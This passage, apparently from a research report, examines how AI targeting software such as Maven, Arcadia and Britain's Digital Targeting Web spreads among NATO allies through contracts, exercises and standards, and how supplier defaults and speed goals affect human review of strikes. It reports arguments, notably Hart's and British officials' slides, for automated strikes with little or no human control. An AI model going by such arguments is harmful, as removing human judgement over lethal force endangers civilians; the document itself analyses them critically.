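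Polish interest in Maven came before NATO's purchase, which gives some reason to doubt that NATO's purchase caused Poland's. *Poland signs AI deal with 'controversial' US tech firm Palantir* (Jones, 2026) traces the talks to 2023, and Świerczyński says the army spent three years analysing Maven. A memorandum with Palantir followed in 2024. Poland also had its own reasons to want faster targeting, since it borders both Ukraine and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

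NATO may still have influenced the choice of product. According to the official account quoted by Rzeczpospolita, the evaluators considered whether the system would work with NATO's operational and strategic commands, which gave an obvious advantage to any candidate those commands already used. The army's limited capacity to develop software also mattered. Świerczyński writes that the army has been trying to build such a system itself but could not, within a few years, match a product that Palantir has been developing for more than a decade. This is close to what Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict, since Poland could pay for the tool more easily than it could develop one.

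The ministry's public statements mostly sought to reassure people about who controls the system. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the ministry's statement that Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system. Warsaw Business Journal adds that Palantir cannot shut the system down remotely. These assurances come from the ministry, and nobody outside the government has tested them. Świerczyński calls the deal a subscription, so Poland will still depend on Palantir's terms when it has to renew, unless it finds an alternative.

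### Arcadia and Berlin's doubts

France is building a system called Arcadia with Mistral AI, Airbus, the defence electronics company Thales and the AI unit of the aerospace company Safran. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, called it "our response to Maven", Ruitenberg reports. Arcadia grew out of a defence ministry project, begun in 2022, to process very large amounts of military data. The army has already tried it in exercises in France and Romania.

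Justel gave two reasons for avoiding Maven. The first was digital sovereignty, by which he meant control over the software and data a country's forces depend on. He also said Maven had not adopted the requirements of Federated Mission Networking, NATO's common specifications for connecting national networks. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the "principles" of those specifications and that the company was working with NATO towards certification. A NATO spokesman said Maven allowed interoperability and that members could choose what they used. Palantir also said it would welcome a connection to Arcadia.

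French officials hope to sell Arcadia to their neighbours. Justel, who was promoting it as a rival to Maven, said that several European partners had told him they had "gone with Maven because there's no choice" and would switch if Europe built an alternative, but he named none of them. The deputy head of France's procurement agency told Reuters that a version of Arcadia would be ready for use in the field by mid-2027, whereas *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) puts its entry into service no earlier than the end of that year.

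In July 2026 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration committing France and Germany to examine "a European sovereign digital backbone" for their armed forces. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* reports that the declaration named Arcadia as a starting point, along with "comparable German solutions". The German armed forces had already excluded Palantir from procurement for their defence cloud. Two domestic intelligence agencies, France's DGSI and Germany's BfV, had chosen software from the French company ChapsVision over Palantir's. The DGSI did so six months after renewing its Palantir contract.

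German officials liked Arcadia less than the declaration suggested. The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* summarises internal government notes that Politico obtained. The officials noted that all of Arcadia's data and technology came from French companies, so adopting it could replace dependence on an American supplier with dependence on French ones. They did not want anything to hold back Germany's own data platform, though they accepted that it would have to exchange information with the French system. According to the notes, the European Commission had set aside €3.3 million for Arcadia, a little over one per cent of the value of Poland's Maven contract, but decided that the project did not qualify as a European defence project of common interest. France can apply again when the project is more mature.

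Germany wants its own platform in service from 2027. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir was not on the shortlist. The person said the remaining candidates would not equal Palantir's product but should deliver about 80 per cent of what the forces need within a year. The Netherlands, which already uses some Palantir software, wants a European replacement within two years. Its arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that Europe had the knowledge but that it was "very fragmented".

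Britain's position is less clear. Its defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that included targeting. Justel said the British were also working on a system similar to Arcadia and discussing how to connect it to Maven.

| Country | Position in late 2026 | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Buyer of Maven | Meets the army's needs and works with NATO commands | Rzeczpospolita |
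| United Kingdom | Palantir partner, developing its own system and discussing a link to Maven | None reported for the separate system | Ruitenberg |
| Netherlands | User of some Palantir software, seeking a replacement | Less dependence on US technology | The Jerusalem Post |
| Germany | Refuser, choosing among other suppliers | National control of data | The Jerusalem Post |
| France | Refuser, building Arcadia | Digital sovereignty and doubts about interoperability | Ruitenberg |

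The table omits Denmark because neither a contract nor a refusal has been confirmed. "Refuser" describes only a government's national purchasing decisions. German and French officers in NATO posts may still work with Maven, and a German major-general, Ruprecht von Butler, described how his colleagues had tested it in a NATO exercise in May 2026.

### Control of supply, or limits on force?

A government could reject Maven because it fears dependence on an American company, in which case it would buy a similar product from a supplier it trusted. If it objected because it thinks such software makes killing too easy, it would attach conditions to any product, whoever made it, such as a ban on using the software to nominate individuals as targets or a minimum time for reviewing each target.

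The governments that refused Maven have acted like governments worried about dependence. France's Arcadia will include a "kill web" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired 'kill web' for battlefield awareness*), a network that links many sensors to many weapons so that forces can strike quickly. Reuters reported that Germany's criteria were capability, speed of delivery and control of data. The German company Helsing unveiled a rival product, Clarity, in November 2026. Reuters describes the market as software to speed up decisions and recommend action, including attacks. None of the reasons officials gave concerned civilian casualties, standards of evidence or the rank of the approving officer.

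The German notes are the best evidence on this point, because officials wrote them for colleagues and had less need to sound diplomatic. The officials worried about who supplied the system. Still, Politico published only extracts, and a lawyer would not record doubts about proportionality in a note about industrial policy.

Some critics outside government do object to the software's role in the use of force. Weeks links Palantir's software to the deaths of Palestinians in Gaza and to the American strike on a school in Iran. Polish campaigners marched in early November to demand an independent public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate before the signing, demands broad enough to cover targeting. The experts quoted in Warsaw Business Journal focused on reliance on the United States and harm to European alternatives. In its assurances, the ministry responded to those concerns in detail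 but did not address how the army would review targets.

Sovereignty over targeting software matters to restraint. An army that cannot inspect its software cannot know why a building received a high score, and an army that cannot change the software may be unable to impose its own limits through it. German control over a German system would make any German rule easier to enforce, whether strict or lax, so restraint would still depend on the policy Germany chose.

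European militaries are turning to different suppliers for increasingly similar functions, which bears on the rival predictions about allies. If the harm comes from speed and misplaced trust, replacing Maven with Arcadia would change little, since French officers would also be given a ranked list. If it comes from an army's procedures, the choice of supplier matters mainly where the supplier's choices become part of those procedures.

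### How a supplier's choices become routine

Default settings are the least visible way for this to happen. Suppose a day's data contain 1,000 objects that might be enemy vehicles. The software gives 300 of them a score of at least 60 per cent, and 90 of those at least 85 per cent. An officer reviewing them in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each object if the threshold is 60 per cent, and nearly seven if it is 85 per cent. The higher threshold gives her more time to check but hides some real vehicles. Whoever sets it decides how much evidence an object needs before she sees it and how long she has to review it. If the threshold came with the product and nobody in the army changed it, the supplier made that decision, perhaps without realising it.

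Other defaults work the same way. A program may require a reason for rejecting a target but none for approving it. It may display the estimate of civilian deaths beside the score or two clicks away. A new version of the model can change every score while the threshold stays at 85.

Customers can resist this. The applications added to NATO's version in 2025 show that the product can be adapted, much as Acharya would expect of an imported norm. Poland's decision to run the software on closed military infrastructure should also keep Palantir from altering it remotely. But the ministry's statement that the armed forces will "decide who has access to what" concerns permissions, and an army that controls access can still use the software's default thresholds.

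Practices also spread through training. New users often learn first from the supplier's employees or from officers of a country that already uses the system. If an instructor demonstrates an approval in twenty seconds, trainees may take that as the normal pace, and some of them will later teach others. An instructor who stops to open the images behind a score teaches trainees to check the evidence. A syllabus would show which habit NATO's users were taught, but purchase announcements rarely include one.

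A supplier's most explicit way to limit how its product is used is to forbid certain uses in the contract. It can also leave a programme, as Google did after its employees protested against Project Maven in 2018. Maven continued with other companies. In 2026 a supplier tried to stay and keep its restrictions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the later court opinion, along with the events that followed:

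- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

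The dispute directly concerned Maven's users because, according to a commentary Weeks quotes, American forces had accessed Claude through Maven on the first day of the Iran war.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the results differ. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model (Associated Press, in Fortune, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'*, 2026). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

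On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for its view that keeping Claude in its systems, or in contractors' work on them, was a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The exclusion therefore now rests on only one of its two legal bases. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

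Each side had a serious argument about who should set limits on force. Anthropic could argue that a company knows the weaknesses of its own model and may decline to sell it for uses it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could answer that elected governments and the law should decide how an army fights, and that voters have no control over a company's terms of use. The government's lawyers also told Judge Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. European governments make the same complaint about depending on Palantir, but here the world's strongest military was making it about an American company.

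Anthropic's terms may have restricted targeting support less than the publicity suggests. A ban on autonomous warfare still allows software to nominate and rank targets as long as a person approves each strike. The ban might cover the "de facto" autonomous weapon that Blanchard and Bruun describe, in which a person approves targets too quickly to judge them, but only if somebody interpreted the clause that way. The surveillance clause protected only Americans, so it would not have helped a Polish or Dutch citizen whose phone records went into an allied database.

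The incentive for other suppliers may have a wider effect than either clause. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Companies that hope for American military contracts have learned that restrictions can lose them the customer and, if the September ruling stands, their place in other contractors' Pentagon work. If they then offer allies the same standard terms, "any lawful use" could enter allied contracts without any European government asking for it. The phrase would also mean different things in different countries, because allies interpret the law differently. For example, an American commander need not treat a building whose status is in doubt quite as NATO's doctrine requires.

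No published contract shows that this has happened in NATO. Rozouvan names two model suppliers in the alliance's version, Mistral and Meta, while the prohibitions at issue were in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. An ally can also write its own conditions. Poland's promises on data suggest that a customer paying $60 million a year has some bargaining power, which it could use to require a record of every approval or to stop the software from nominating people as targets.

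### What a purchase cannot show

A contract shows who adopted a tool, when, and for how much, but it seldom covers what an officer does with a target. The public details of Poland's deal do not directly address any of the five measures of a permissive practice. The two allies in the warehouse case could sign identical contracts even though their reviews are very different.

A signed contract also does not show that a military is using Maven. Poland's five-year term had not started when it signed, so its contract is evidence only of intention. NATO's accreditation shows that staff are allowed to use Maven on classified networks for real operations, but not how often they have accepted its recommendations. Conversely, a country without a contract may act on Maven's output every day if a partner or a NATO headquarters passes it targets.

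Sellers and buyers wrote most of the record, and both gain from a favourable description. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that the software has been proved on every serious battlefield. Even if true, that claim is about effectiveness. A system that reliably finds enemy vehicles can still encourage officers to approve too many strikes.

Other documents would reveal more about conduct: the settings in force on a given day, the logs of approvals and rejections, the training syllabus and the legal advice. Logs from before and after installation would be the most useful because they could show whether officers began to reject fewer targets or decide faster. The official Polish account mentions checks by the intelligence services, an analysis of military needs by the General Staff and approval of the contract by the state's legal office. It does not mention an Article 36 weapons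 review, and lawyers are unsure whether that duty applies to decision support.

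## Joint exercises, training and national doctrine

Officers often first use new software in an exercise, so exercises are better evidence of conduct than contracts are. Exercises also have an advantage over war as evidence, because the people who write the scenario know which buildings hold ammunition and which hold flour. They could count how often staff approved a wrong target, and also record how long each review took. Public accounts of NATO's exercises with Maven mostly give the number of participants instead.

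### Maven in NATO's headquarters exercises

The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, designs and directs NATO's largest headquarters exercises, in which staff officers command simulated forces. NATO first used Maven in one of them, Steadfast Deterrence, in May 2025, about two months after buying it. Colonel David of Task Force Maven treated that exercise as an introduction and said the operational command's first real test would be Steadfast Duel later that year (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025).

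In August 2025 more than 100 people took a Maven course at the centre, with separate versions for general users and developers. Palantir's developers and David's task force also helped the centre and NATO's command at Brunssum, in the Netherlands, to write episodes for Steadfast Duel, where NATO staff would first seriously try the software. Palantir's help was practical because few other people knew the software well. But a scenario written with the supplier's help may contain mostly problems the software handles well, and an officer who has only seen it succeed has little reason to doubt it.

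The naval captain in charge of Maven at Brunssum said it would let NATO "first do things better, and then do better things". The first part of his remark describes a faster version of the existing procedure, and the second describes a new one, which software teams may write. A data manager at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre said his group could give users a working tool within days and refine it from their comments. NATO's targeting doctrine, by comparison, dates from 2021. The same account (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied Command Transformation, had made the centre responsible for introducing AI into NATO's training. Its staff want to automate the script of events that participants face.

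NATO commands received Maven at different times. The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, still lacked it in March 2026, during the Norwegian-led exercise Cold Response. Its deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, expected it to arrive in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he told Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. He wanted clear constraints on AI and care over how staff entered and extracted data. The exercise is therefore evidence only of what one headquarters expected of Maven before its staff could use it.

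Steadfast Deterrence 2026 ended on 13 May after nine days. About 8,000 people took part, including representatives of all 32 member states. It was the first exercise to include every headquarters in NATO's operational command, including Norfolk, according to the official statement in Ukrinform's *NATO concludes Steadfast Deterrence 2026 exercise in Europe* (2026). If Morley's timetable held, Norfolk's staff had used Maven for five weeks at most when the exercise began. The Joint Warfare Centre (2026) reported that all these headquarters were now using Maven, as were nearly 550 people at the centre itself. Those 550 were helping to run the exercise, so the figure is weak evidence about targeting. The centre gave no review times, error counts or numbers of rejected targets. Less than six weeks later, NATO declared the system fully operational.

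Allies also train inside American headquarters. In Warfighter Exercise 26-03, the US Army's V Corps and allied partners simulated the defence of NATO's eastern flank. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes Maven's role in the exercise as "a digital spotter". An allied officer attached to such a headquarters learns the American routine regardless of which software her own ministry has bought.

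An exercise could measure how many more errors staff make when they have less time to review targets. For example, the directors could plant 50 false targets in a list of 500 and give the same list to two teams, one with ten minutes for each target and the other with one minute. If the first team approved five false targets and the second approved 20, commanders would know the effect of the faster routine, and lawyers could use the figure in their arguments. NATO may already do this in private. If so, publishing the method without the scores would at least show smaller allies what to look for.

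### ASGARD, and what NATO learns from Ukraine

The British Army took its own system, Project ASGARD, to Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in 2025. ASGARD is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets from much greater distances, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, which says the army will upgrade the prototype in stages beyond 2026. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025), by Noah Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson, lists ASGARD with other trials that displayed advanced connections between units on the battlefield. Neither account gives figures on how many targets soldiers using ASGARD correctly identified, or how long a person looked at each. Better connections might help Ally B in the warehouse case, whose captain needed another country's drone footage.

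Practices also reach NATO from non-members such as Ukraine. Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, puts drone video, radar data, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared digital map. Ukraine's armed forces have developed it since 2016, and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 they updated it frequently in response to requests from frontline users. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this bottom-up development with the Pentagon's centrally managed plan to link its own forces.

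Ukrainian developers have tested Delta for several years at CWIX, NATO's largest interoperability exercise. They began with one technical standard in one subject area. By 2024 they were testing five standards in 13 areas and exchanging a full operational picture with allied systems, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024). In 2025, at the naval drone exercise REPMUS in Portugal, Ukraine joined the multinational "red team", which plays the enemy. The team used Delta to coordinate more than 100 uncrewed craft, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian combat system DELTA became primary command platform for combined multinational team*.

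At REPMUS, allied crews worked under Delta, a Ukrainian command system, for three weeks, which gave them more exposure to it than a technical test would have. But the crews were playing the enemy and had little reason to practise NATO's legal checks, so they probably learned more about speed and coordination than about those checks. Delta has not displaced the American system. A spokeswoman for Allied Command Transformation told Janes that Delta "has not been adopted/adapted by NATO", though she thought planners of joint operations could potentially use it.

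Methods spread more easily than the software. *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (Defense One, 2026) reports that after the artillery exercise Dynamic Front that February, the US general in charge said he wanted decoy drones, an idea taken from Ukraine, and ammunition that could withstand the jamming seen there.

Tollast and colleagues describe a lesson from Ukraine that matters more for civilians. Satellite images often arrive too late to catch a moving target, so intercepted radio signals have become critical for finding one quickly. But a signal locates a transmitter and may not show who else is in the building. Direction-finding also becomes less accurate with distance, and an enemy can broadcast false signals. Tollast and colleagues say staff need to look at the target with a drone, aircraft or satellite before they strike, unless it is in remote, unpopulated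 country. An army that used signals to strike quickly but skipped this check would be accepting weaker evidence.

Some of this experience also reaches allies as advice about rules. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the charity Dignitas Ukraine, told a conference in Sydney in December 2025 that old military standards and procedures may no longer apply because everything now has to be constantly adjustable. In a podcast made for the same event, the NATO official Marco Criscuolo said he expected the human role to move from "full control" to "orchestration of assets", with a person stepping in when a case is ambiguous. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* reports both remarks. Criscuolo was making a forecast, and he asked for transparency because of the legal and ethical stakes. But if officers come to see "orchestration" as good practice, the expectation that a person examines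 every target will have weakened without any parliament voting on the change.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain's Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons that mostly exist already. In a hypothetical case from POST, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, and the system alerts a commander that a drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system proposes the best-placed weapon. The government has announced £1 billion for the plan and promised a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. Sylvia and Thomson thought progress would be hard to judge, because officials had set no end state and no measurable outcomes beyond more "scale, pace and precision" by 2030. They expected the real test to be NATO's next Steadfast Defender exercise, in 2027.

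The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists problems for companies to solve. The ministry wants software that automatically identifies targets from every available source and presents them to users. It wants coalition partners to work in the same digital environment, with access that changes according to the mission and the time. It also wants to send British targeting data directly to an ally's weapon, using NATO standards. According to techUK's *Introducing the Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book*, the first problem the ministry put to industry was how Britain could work better within NATO's targeting enterprise.

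A direct link to an ally's weapon makes conditions on a strike easier to lose. Suppose a British officer approves an attack on a depot for three in the morning, when the street outside will be empty. Unless the message makes the hour a binding condition, an allied battery that receives the coordinates could fire at noon, when people may be there. The ministry asks companies how to preserve "handling caveats" when they combine data, but these normally govern who may see information, and a strike needs conditions on how the recipient may use it.

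The ministry's position on human control is reassuring, but its wording is confusing. One requirement is that humans stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, that leaves the decisions to the machine. In the example printed beside it, however, human operators validate the software's output and make sure it complies with the rules of engagement. Officials probably meant that the AI should augment decision making and humans should take the decisions. The mistake would matter if a company wrote its software from the requirement and ignored the example.

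Also in March 2026, officials showed companies slides with blunter language. One strategic principle was "automation by default, human by exception", and another was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues obtained the slides for their August 2026 study, which also draws on interviews and conversations with officials, service members, outside experts and industry figures. They found little agreement about what the Web would change. One senior policymaker told them that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Practitioners often had no common understanding of how their own jobs would change.

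Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the study, though RUSI says it kept its independence. The recommendation that allies make their targeting systems more interoperable suits firms that sell such systems, so it deserves more scepticism. The study's sharpest criticism, of officials' faith in speed, does not obviously benefit the sponsors.

That criticism is aimed at the second principle. The three researchers argue that legal reviews, technical checks and security procedures are extra steps that take time even when software performs part of them, so it makes no sense to expect them to speed up targeting.

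The objection is right if the comparison is with having no check at all, but officials could answer that they are comparing new checks with old ones. Looking up a building on the no-strike list might take an analyst ten minutes and a program one second, and the faster check removes a delay without removing protection. A check can also save time later if it stops a battery from wasting shells on a decoy. Neither answer covers judgements about proportionality, which nobody can make just by consulting a list. The problem with the principle is the word "must", because a legal adviser who needs twenty minutes to decide whether a dual-use mobile phone mast is a lawful target has broken it, and her superiors have a stated reason to ask her for less.

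"Human by exception" has a different weakness. If software proposed 500 targets a day and referred the most doubtful five per cent to a person, officers would examine 25 targets and nobody would examine the other 475. Officers could catch errors only where the software's own score was low. A food store that scored 96 per cent because lorries visit it at night would never reach them. Officials may have meant the phrase for data processing, where it is much less alarming. The nearest principle in the published *Challenge Book* is "Assume automation; prove trust". Sylvia's later RUSI paper, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026), also lists trust among the conditions for the project's success.

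### Whose standard applies in a coalition?

Doctrine can fall behind even when a government has an AI policy. An essay published in 2026 on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, argues that this has already happened in Australia and that Australian commanders in coalitions "operate to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool".

The essay opens at 02:47 in a combined operations centre. An ally's model has recommended a strike with a confidence of 0.94, and the Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has studied the target for sixteen hours. The Australian legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The legal officer answers, but the essay leaves the answer out. The commander then puts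 an improvised question to the ally's intelligence staff and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for six months.

This is one practitioner's account. The writer claims to have "been in the room" but names no operation, date or partner, and cites no second case. The scene partly contradicts the claim, because an Australian lawyer was on the radio and the commander stopped to ask whose rules applied. A case in which nobody asked would be stronger evidence. The essay also does not establish that the ally's standard was looser than Australia's. There is better evidence of a gap in Australia's guidance. Its defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles, but the doctrine that would turn them into steps for an officer with ninety seconds to decide was still under review. Classified instructions could fill the gap, but in the essay's scene the commander's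 training had included no procedure for that situation.

The essay then drafts five procedures that a unit could try before its next exercise:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model's name and a warning about the data, and the commander repeats each item before approving.
- Staff flag any target that comes from a partner's model or from one whose supplier has recently updated it. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires fuller records.
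- A second officer must agree above a set level of expected civilian harm, or whenever the recommendation comes from a partner.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the evidence would hold up without the AI and whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike.
- The unit reviews every AI-recommended strike afterwards and sends the record up to the people who write doctrine.

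In the essay's scene, the legal officer would have six seconds for each of the five questions. A script can remind a lawyer what to ask, but it doesn't add time to check the answers. The second-officer rule would do more because it would require someone to wait.

These drafts resemble what Acharya calls localization, since they add national checks to an imported tool without rejecting it. They could also spread, because if an Australian unit ran the call-and-response in a joint operations centre, American and British officers would hear it every night and might copy it. The essay recommends three changes above unit level. The defence department should publish a framework that sets a standard for each phase of targeting, each tempo and each role the AI plays. Officer training and staff colleges should teach authority over AI-recommended strikes. Lawyers should review a decision-support system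 again whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model inside it. The essay's example of a change of supplier is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which came while doctrine was still being written.

### The case for striking more targets

In Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, the argument for speed comes from a retired air vice-marshal who spent more than thirty years as a Royal Air Force intelligence officer. Mike Hart now advises Oracle, a company that sells cloud computing. He reasons as follows:

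1. NATO built its targeting system for insurgents and weak states. In Libya in 2011 it struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day, and one officer complained of "Post-it note" methods.
2. A war with a state of comparable strength would require hundreds a day, while the enemy jammed communications and attacked headquarters.
3. NATO has too few trained targeting staff, so software must raise capacity more than tenfold without adding people.
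4. Ships, aircraft and ground units must be able to find and strike targets when cut off from their commanders, so those commanders must delegate authority in advance.
5. A system with that capacity, if an enemy can see it, helps to deter the war.

Hart proposes a "command rheostat" that adjusts human control to the target. Humans would keep tight control over strikes on strategic targets that might provoke nuclear escalation, while automated systems would engage targets such as artillery that must be hit faster than a person can decide. He also wants lawyers and politicians trained to accept limited, and sometimes no, direct human control over lethal force.

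Others have set themselves even higher rates, although the published figures count different things.

| Rate | What it counts | Standing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 a day, Libya, 2011 | Targets NATO dealt with | Hart's own figure | Hart |
| Nearly 900 in 12 hours, Iran, 2026 | US strikes | Press and analysts' reports | Tollast and colleagues |
| Up to 2,000 a day, Ukraine, 2025 | Successful strikes supported by Delta | Ukrainian government figure | POST |
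| 1,500 in 24 hours | Targets fired on | Goal of the US command behind Dynamic Front | Defense One |
| 3,000 a day | Targets identified | One European general's wish | Tollast and colleagues |

The Dynamic Front goal is 50 to 75 times Hart's figure for Libya. A second goal is to shoot down 600 to 1,200 ballistic missiles in the same 24 hours. Few people would want a committee to deliberate before intercepting a missile, so this part of the demand for speed does not raise the problems of choosing targets on the ground.

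Hart's point about the scale of a major war is well supported. Tollast and colleagues list what a single Russian combined arms army might present to British staff: 170 drone crews in one recent case, some 40 to 45 headquarters, and dozens or even scores of medium-range air defence systems. When a gun has just fired on friendly troops, there is also good evidence that it is hostile, and every minute of review gives it time to fire again. In open country, a rule that lets a junior officer strike back at once may cause no harm to civilians.

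Hart concludes more from the Libyan figure than it supports. He gives no source for it and accepts that the shortage of aircraft explains part of it. NATO was also acting under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, so a mistaken strike would have undermined the campaign's purpose. Some of what looked to him like a slow system may have been deliberate restraint, and a single daily total is not enough to distinguish the two.

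Whether the tenfold increase leaves time for human judgement depends on which work the software takes over. Suppose staff now spend 30 working hours on a target, 28 of them collecting and matching data and two judging it. With ten times as many targets, the same staff would have three hours for each. If software cuts the data work to one hour, they still have two hours for judgement. If the data work takes two and a half hours, they have thirty minutes. Hart's article does not give this breakdown, but his acceptance of strikes without direct human control suggests that he would give up human judgement in some cases.

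High targeting rates do not guarantee results either. Tollast and colleagues note that the campaigns in Gaza and Iran reached historic speed and scale, but neither had yet produced a strategic victory. There is some evidence that Ukraine's hunt for Russian drone crews drew reconnaissance away from supply depots whose loss would have hurt Russia more. An army could hold a capacity for 1,500 targets in reserve as a deterrent and still review targets carefully on an ordinary day. But its officers will have trained at the higher pace and are likely to work that way in a crisis.

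### Exercises and doctrine on the five measures

Official aims are clearest on volume, and all of them call for an increase. The British slides included the goal "XX targets in XX time", with the numbers left blank.

It is unclear whether targeting webs will give officers more evidence or less. A web that sends a drone to check a radar contact gives an officer more evidence than she has now. But Tollast and colleagues also think British plans could allow a drone to investigate a satellite's detection and pass coordinates to an artillery unit within seconds, with no person involved. The two designs use nearly the same equipment but differ in whether someone must look at the drone's pictures before the gun fires.

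Review is likely to become shorter and to be done by more junior people, and the RUSI study partly agrees with the side it criticises on this. Its researchers say that in a large war commanders will inevitably cause significant civilian harm, sometimes unintentionally, and that ministers must get used to bearing the consequences of decisions they did not make. But an official told them that people can judge the damage from a strike at once on social media, which leads to demands that ministers answer for it. The researchers infer that ministers will probably tolerate less risk as a result. To reconcile these two pressures, the study suggests that ministers delegate within more precise limits. For example, a captain might be allowed to strike any gun that is firing, provided it is more than 500 metres from a house.

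The exercise record has the least detail on civilian harm. The Joint Warfare Centre's announcements mention neither casualty limits nor simulated civilian deaths. According to Tollast and colleagues, the British ministry has recently pointed to weaknesses in its own policies for reducing and responding to civilian harm. Software can include tools that protect civilians, but the researchers could not establish whether or when forces turn them on.

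British plans are strictest about record-keeping. The UK Ministry of Defence wants audit trails that nobody can alter and evidence kept for later scrutiny. If the companies deliver this, investigators will be able to reconstruct a strike in far more detail than from a paper file. But *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), by Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm and raises doubts about human control. Even a perfect log showing that a captain approved a strike at 14:02 on a score of 91 per cent would not show who was in the building.

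## Technical and data-sharing standards in NATO

In the warehouse case, Ally B's captain approved a strike without seeing the drone film that had made Ally A refuse. Whether allied staff can see one another's evidence depends largely on technical standards, the agreed rules for file formats, network connections and data markings. The standards can also let the owner of an image mark it as secret, as releasable only to certain countries or as off limits for targeting. NATO publishes its rulebook for making standards and many of the standards, so they are easier to check than claims about exercises, although they show only what allies agreed to do.

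### How allies agree a standard

In a NATO standardization agreement, or STANAG, member states agree to implement a common standard, wholly or in part, with or without reservations. NATO (2017) counted more than 1,200 STANAGs. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) gives mid-air refuelling, ammunition sizes and intelligence-sharing formats as examples. Some STANAGs cover procedure rather than equipment. NATO's targeting doctrine is one of these, so the United States could enter a reservation to it in 2021.

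NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the process. Suppose that after the warehouse strike Ally A wants a new rule: before approving any target that software has nominated, an officer must look at an image less than an hour old. The proposal would go roughly like this:

1. A sends it to the NATO committee responsible for the subject. Committee staff ask every ally whether it sees the need and has people to help. If too few do, the idea ends there.
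2. The committee gives the job to a working group. Before writing anything new, the group must look for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it could modify, then for a civilian body to work with.
3. The committee also sets the conditions the draft must meet before NATO can issue it. It may consider which allies contribute most to the capability, so American support could matter more than most.
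4. Each ally replies. It can ratify and implement the standard now or later, in either case with reservations if it wants them. It can also refuse to ratify, or not take part.
5. If the replies meet the conditions and nobody has objected, the Standardization Office asks the allies to agree by silence. After ten working days without an objection, it issues the standard.

Ally B could escape this rule without blocking it. It could ratify with a reservation for time-sensitive targets, the ones its captains are most likely to strike without a fresh image. It could also apply the rule only in multinational operations, an option mentioned in the directive's suggestions for how allies might assess their own progress. B's captains would then check images in coalition operations and return to 90-second approvals in national ones. Under the directive, committees are to encourage slow allies, but there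 is no penalty, and an ally can change its reply at any time.

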